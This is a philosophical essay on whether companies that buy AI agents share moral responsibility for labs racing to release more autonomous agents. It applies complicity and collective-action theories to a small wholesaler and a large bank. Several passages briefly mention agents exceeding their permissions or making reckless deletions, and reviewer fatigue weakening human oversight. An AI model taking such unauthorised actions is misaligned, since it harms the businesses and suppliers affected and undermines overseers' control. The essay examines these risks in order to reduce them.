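Whether subscriptions increase spending on AI is disputed. In *How should one feel morally about using chatbots?*, Brendan Long argues that the big AI companies aren't short of funds, and that OpenAI would sell shares if it needed another billion dollars. He says a $20 subscription might raise the price of those shares slightly, which helps existing shareholders but doesn't add to spending on AI. *Cancelling GPT subscription* argues instead that investors pay for expensive training because they expect customers to pay later, and that they would lose interest if everyone used the free version.

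That reply shows that customers matter collectively, which Budolfson never denied. Still, a single purchase is probably more likely to affect what a lab does than a single T-shirt sale is to affect Richard's basement business. Suppose each extra dollar of yearly revenue adds $10 to a lab's value, and the lab raises money by selling a tenth of itself. Each extra dollar from customers then brings in another dollar from investors. A lab may also order computing power based on a sales forecast, which each contract raises slightly. OpenAI's reported trouble raising money also makes it harder to assume that labs can always replace customers' money with funding from elsewhere.

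These considerations suggest a chance between the two in the table, but nobody outside the labs has the data to estimate it. The harm is even less certain. At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm exceeds the buyer's $500 if an earlier release does more than $50 million of damage, and anyone who shares Kulveit's fears would put the damage far higher. Treating the harm as infinite doesn't help. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, points out that expected value can't settle some threshold cases that involve infinities. If human extinction counted as infinitely bad, any purchase with the slightest chance of hastening it, even a notebook from a shop that uses an AI agent, would be infinitely bad too.

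### Helping and taking part

Some philosophers think people can have a reason to hold back even if doing so would change nothing. Julia Nefsky distinguishes two ways to answer the excuse that one person's act makes no difference. One is to argue, as Kagan does, that it might make a difference. The other is to accept that it doesn't and look for another reason to hold back.

Nefsky takes the second approach. She argues that an act can help to bring something about without making a difference, as long as the outcome could still fail to happen because too few people act. A vote for a candidate helps her win if it is cast while the race is still open, even if she ends up winning by 10,000 votes, but not if it is cast after she has secured victory.

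By this standard, a contract probably doesn't help bring about AI agents as such, since labs seem set to build them anyway. It may well help determine how quickly labs make agents more autonomous and which safeguards they leave on by default, because those outcomes are less settled. Nefsky's account gives the buyer a reason to hold back, but perhaps a weak one. A firm with a real backlog of invoices could accept that reason and still decide that clearing the backlog matters more.

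Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, goes further in his book *Complicity* (2000). According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of one of his talks, he challenges the common assumptions that people are responsible only for harm they made a difference to and only for harm they could control. A group can do terrible damage even when no single member made a difference to it or could control it. Kutz proposes that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does. To take part in this sense, they must act with the aim of doing their share of a collective project.

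Kutz's examples of people connected to harm include someone who buys a table made of wood from a destroyed rainforest and someone who helps design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. Most companies that buy agents are like the table buyer, because they want their invoices paid and aren't trying to help a lab beat its rivals. A company that works with a lab to design its next, more autonomous agent is closer to the car designer, because it shares the lab's goal. Even then, the company shares responsibility only if the project is wrong, which it may be if the lab cuts safety tests to launch before a rival, but not if it builds the agent carefully.

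In *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, Atenasio (2018) objects that theories based on people's intentions don't give a compelling reason why joining a group should make someone responsible for what other members do. The objection matters less for a company that helps to design an agent, because the company can be held responsible for its own advice. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* raises the question of whether "complicity" is the right word for harms like climate change, which differ greatly from the legal cases. In law, an accomplice helps with a crime, and releasing an agent early generally isn't a crime.

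Buyers might instead deserve blame for giving money to companies that do wrong. Budolfson thinks slack weakens this charge as well, because buying one chicken doesn't benefit a factory farm if it doesn't change what the farm earns. But a company that buys an agent often pays the lab directly. Even if Long is right that the money doesn't speed anything up, it leaves the lab's shareholders slightly better off. This gives buyers a reason to choose a careful lab over a reckless one when the products are otherwise similar, but hardly a reason to avoid agents altogether.

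### Buying, granting access and asking for more

The charge that buyers share responsibility for the race combines three acts that affect labs differently: buying an agent, running it with broad access, and asking a lab for more autonomy. A company can do any one of these without the others.

| Act | What the lab receives | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an agent | Money and one more sale | Small for most contracts, and unclear about which features the buyer wanted |
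| Running it with broad access | Perhaps usage data, and more money if the buyer pays by use | Mostly indirect, since the main danger is an accident |
| Asking for more autonomy | A statement of what the buyer will pay for | Potentially large if the lab values the customer |

A company that limits an agent to one mailbox may pay the lab as much as one that gives it access to the whole network. The first company's restrictions protect its suppliers but do little to slow the race. That company might also have bought the agent despite its autonomy, but the lab can't tell that from the sale.

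However, labs do learn from how customers use agents. Anthropic partly justified its new default in Claude Code by citing how rarely users refused permission prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes another way a buyer's habits could affect later models. People who oversee AI for long periods lose some of the skill and attention the job requires. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so a reviewer who approves a reckless deletion by reflex might in effect teach a later model that such deletions are acceptable.

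A company that lets the people reviewing its agents become tired or lose their skills might make future agents less safe without asking a lab for anything. This can happen only if the lab trains on the company's data, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present it as a possible feedback loop. They ask companies that deploy agents to train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate reviewers and keep up the skills that reviewing requires.

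The risk of asking for more autonomy depends on the kind of autonomy a company requests. An agent that works all night in a sandbox without stopping for approval needs no wider access, and a lab can build it without making the model more willing to exceed its permissions. Asking for an agent that never gives up is riskier, because a more persistent model may also take more unauthorised actions. OpenAI faced this trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra. A buyer who demands only a higher completion rate may be asking for the same trade-off without realising it.

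### A small firm and a large customer

A wholesaler with 40 employees might pay $200 a month for an agent. If the lab earns $20 billion a year, that is about one part in eight million of its revenue. The wholesaler buys a standard product and never speaks to anyone who plans releases. Budolfson's reply fits this firm well. The firm deserves almost no blame for the race, though it may deserve serious blame if its agent leaks a supplier's bank details.

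Suppose a bank spends $200 million a year with the same lab, or 1% of the lab's revenue, and says it will renew only if the agent can make payments without approval by March. The slack that absorbs the wholesaler's demand may not absorb the bank's. In Budolfson's own example, a single order for 4,000 T-shirts on top of the usual 15,000 would take Richard past his threshold. If the bank's demand has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing the release forward, and an earlier release does the same $2 million of harm as before, the expected harm is $200,000. The bank might also influence other companies, and other banks may well copy it if it is prominent. Kagan leaves such effects out of his calculation but says they are often significant.

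*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarises a scale, devised by the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, that can be used to grade the two companies' responsibility. It runs from people with no causal role in a wrong, through contributors who may or may not deserve blame, to co-principals, who carry out the wrong together. The wholesaler is at most a contributor who deserves no blame. The bank could be a blameworthy contributor if it knew, or should have known, that its deadline would cut into testing. It would be a co-principal only if it planned the rushed release with the lab.

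Even a large customer can't always get a lab to accept its terms. Anthropic, for example, refused the US government's. Because labs can refuse, pressure from a customer doesn't excuse a lab that gives in.

Many small buyers reach labs through product builders. A company like Cursor combines many programmers' demand into one large account, so it can ask a lab for changes that no single programmer could get. The builder has a responsibility much like the bank's, because it chooses which customer complaints to pass on and can ask for a model that stays within its limits as well as one that asks fewer questions.

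### Benefits and better controls

Buyers can also argue that they do more good than harm. Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents can help people do more, such as by guiding a blind person through busy staircases. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. The $2 million of harm in the example was what remained after subtracting such benefits. If an extra month of using the agent were worth more than the month of testing it replaced, Kagan's reasoning would count in favour of the purchase.

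The benefits that count in favor of speed are those of getting the agent earlier. A company that waits a month for an invoice agent loses one month of savings but still gets the savings from every later month. A flaw that another month of testing would have caught could do irreversible damage. The case for speed is stronger for an agent that helps doctors treat an urgent illness than for most agents that do office work, which can usually wait.

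Buyers who demand better controls might also make agents safer. In surveys, many companies say that such controls would influence what they buy. The bank could refuse to renew until the lab offered separate permissions for each task and a delay before permanent deletions. Once the lab had built these controls, it could offer them to the wholesaler too. A large customer can help other people more this way than by leaving the market.

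The wholesaler can't use this defence as easily. If its contract is too small to hasten a release, the wholesaler can't take credit for a lab's new safety features either. The wholesaler can still choose narrower permission settings, which protect its suppliers whatever the lab does.

Better controls can lead more companies to buy agents, which was part of Nvidia's aim in securing OpenClaw. If a bank demands both tighter permissions and an early release, an AI lab may sell more agents but have less time to test the model. The bank would do more to slow the race by agreeing in its contract to wait until the lab finishes testing, because the lab would then have less reason to fear losing customers to a faster rival.
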